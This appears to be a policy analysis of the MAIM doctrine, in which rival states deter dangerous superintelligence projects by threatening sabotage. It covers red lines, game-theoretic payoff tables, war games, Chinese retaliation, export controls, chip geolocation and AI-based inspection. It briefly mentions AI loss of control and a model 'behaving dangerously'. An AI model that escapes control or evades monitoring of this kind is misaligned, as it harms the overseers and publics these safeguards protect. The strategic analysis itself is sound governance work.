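A government cannot time an attack well if it doesn't know how advanced its rival's AI is. It would probably notice a very large project, since everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that an American superintelligence cluster would use so much energy that nobody could hide it. But a satellite image doesn't show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capability are imprecise, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the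 balance of power.

MIRI worries that a recursion might be too quick for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could help governments enforce an earlier limit. Their answer is more convincing about speed than about visibility, because inspections would need a rival's consent. The threat of sabotage might help to obtain that consent, but the rival might instead hide its work better.

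Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack gives the victim something definite to respond to, whereas a developer can add chips and automate its research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research by a huge fleet of AI systems as one line. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. But crossing the AI research line may be harder to detect than a power grid failure, because a lab where AI does 90 per cent of the research may look much the same from outside as one where it does all of it.

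The damage from sabotage may also be too small to deter a government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country which abandons its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a government and sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of preventing it. Continuing is then worth 30 on average, minus the remaining cost of the project, compared with nothing for giving up. The government should therefore continue unless that cost is more than 30 or the attack would do some further harm.

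Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that carries on, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. These are good reasons to think threats could slow a rival, though that would achieve much less than deterring it.

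MAIM could also encourage a government to attack too early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make early attacks tempting in any race, and that MAIM would reduce the temptation by making each side's likely responses clearer. They are right that MAIM did not create this temptation, but preparing for sabotage can increase it, because access to a rival's network may disappear with the next software update. An agency that expects to lose its access has a reason to use it before the danger justifies an attack.

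Finally, a government might respond to something that never happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the site. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments should discuss the steps of escalation beforehand and keep talking as events unfold. This should help them interpret deliberate signals, but it would help less after an unexplained cooling failure, because a government that practised secret sabotage would deny involvement whether or not it was responsible.

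Delaney estimates the probability that MAIM describes what will happen, taking China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American developers by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down to avoid a major war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and American sabotage of China would need separate ones because the United States has the lead and far more chips.

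### What models and war games add

Much of the disagreement about sabotage is over how governments rank four outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare their own ranking with the one that advocates of racing usually assume. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned, and only their order matters.

| | Neither country races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
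|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual assumption | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The usual assumption is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although they would score 3 each if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of winning because dominance is uncertain, and the value of a mutual race because it is so dangerous. In their version, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. A suspicious government would therefore probably race anyway.

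*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Reliable information about the rival might then be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, information would not be enough, and an agreement would also need penalties. Sabotage could be one such penalty, but using it without an agreement would destroy the trust that mutual restraint depends on in a trust dilemma.

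In the model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage between the United States and China is the dominant outcome. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first make the rivalry worse. Once Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse and loss of control, cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise calculates how harmful a race must be before a pause serves a state's own interests. The models cannot be used to determine which payoffs are right, but their results suggest that a government's view of the danger from AI itself may matter as much as its view of its rival.

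War games give some idea of how people might act on such views. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. That response would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures, which is worrying because those procedures give other officials a chance to question whether the advantage is real.

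### How China could retaliate

China would find lost computing power much harder to replace than the United States would. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei makes only one or two units of advanced computing capacity for every 100 made in the United States. If that is right and each country lost two units in an exchange of attacks, the United States could replace them with 2 per cent of a year's production, while China would need one or two years of Huawei's. Chinese developers also use imported and rented chips, so the gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, but they would still have less spare capacity.

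The United States has more to lose in other ways because its labs are ahead. An equal delay on both sides would not extend their lead, and a longer delay on the American side would shrink it. Fear of losing scarce chips might make China cautious, but it might also make China quicker to retaliate if it expected more attacks.

China could also respond without breaking into anything. Harris and Harris report that China is the only manufacturer of many prefabricated components in American data centres. They expect that it could delay deliveries of generators and transformers without announcing a policy, and American buyers might blame ordinary supply problems. It would be hard to prove that such delays were deliberate, and they could hold up a new data centre for longer than most cyberattacks.

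A missile attack on an American data centre is much less likely. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that American commanders could be sure carried conventional warheads, so even a limited strike might start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country fighting a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. They think a country might risk war if its rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two powers might already be close to war over it.

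In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI or to deny them to a rival. American sabotage could give Chinese leaders both motives. It would suggest that Washington meant to keep those benefits from China, and that China might have to act soon to get them.

### How Beijing might read an operation

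China's government already accuses the United States of large-scale hacking and suspects backdoors in American chips, so Chinese investigators who found American code in a developer's network would probably not assume it was harmless.

They would also struggle to tell what the code was for, since the same access can be used to copy data or corrupt it. Beijing might therefore mistake an operation that Washington had approved as espionage for the start of an attack. If the same data centre had an accident a week later, an attack would seem much more likely, even if the Americans had nothing to do with the accident.

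China's reaction would also depend on the target. If the United States exposed Chinese officers who were stealing from American labs, Beijing would probably protest and expel some Americans. Both governments know how such disputes usually go. Sabotaging a commercial developer that had stolen nothing would look more like an attempt to hold back China as a whole, especially alongside export controls.

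Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is itself aggression, and that threatening to sabotage such a project can be self-defence. Beijing could apply this argument to the American project that Harris and Harris propose, whose stated aim is a substantial and lasting lead over China.

### Export controls and smuggling enforcement

Washington can slow China's AI progress without sabotage by restricting Chinese access to chips. Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who described American controls on AI hardware as the main limit on Chinese progress. To make such controls harder to evade, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that sellers should need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfers, and that more inspectors should visit data centres to check that the chips are still there.

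The chips themselves could help limit smuggling. A chip could measure how long signals take to arrive from several known places and use this to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It might also need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues designed these measures mainly against terrorists and small hostile states, and expect them to reduce smuggling without ending it.

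Controls have drawbacks too. They encourage China to develop its own chips, and Harris and Harris think Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are making progress. A chip that reports its location or can be disabled from abroad would also confirm some of Beijing's fears about American hardware. Smuggling, overseas rental and more efficient training methods weaken the controls' effect.

Even so, export controls are a better way to gain time than sabotage in most circumstances. They last for years without secret access and are less likely to injure bystanders. Because they are public, the two governments can also bargain over them. A president could offer to license more chips in return for inspections, but could not easily offer to stop sabotage he denied was happening.

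### Agreements and the incident channel

A verified limit on AI development could gain more time than export controls, since it would slow both countries. Harris and Harris doubt that China or Russia would honour one, because Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and China reportedly refuses to discuss its nuclear build-up. These are good reasons to reject an agreement based on trust, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want one based on verification and penalties. They note that rivals managed substantial cooperation during the Cold War, but admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing limits on AI.

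Verification is not ready either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a data centre's code and report only whether the developer was obeying the rules, so human inspectors would not learn the developer's secrets. They call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. In 2025, Harris and Harris believed that tamper-proof monitoring on chips was years away. An agreement may come too late if superintelligence arrives before such methods work. This is probably the best reason to keep some means of disruption in reserve.

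Other proposals depend less on slowing anyone down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of attack. The United States could start on resilience without knowing how close China was, and the work would also help against other dangers.

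In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, but only if each government believes at least some of what the other tells it. Suppose a Chinese model starts behaving dangerously and Beijing asks whether Americans have tampered with it. If they had, American officials would have to reveal a covert action or lie about a possible loss of control. If Beijing later discovered the lie, it would have little reason to believe later messages.

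Ordinary counterintelligence could continue alongside the dialogue, because governments have long spied on each other while negotiating. Continuing sabotage would be much harder to reconcile with the dialogue, because inspectors would need access to data centres, and a government that feared sabotage would worry about what they might do there.

A conditional threat would fit better. The United States could promise not to interfere with projects that stayed within agreed limits and warn that it might disrupt any that broke them. This is close to the more cooperative form of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. But to disrupt a project quickly, American operators would probably need to get into its network in advance, and China might discover the intrusion while it was still keeping the agreement.
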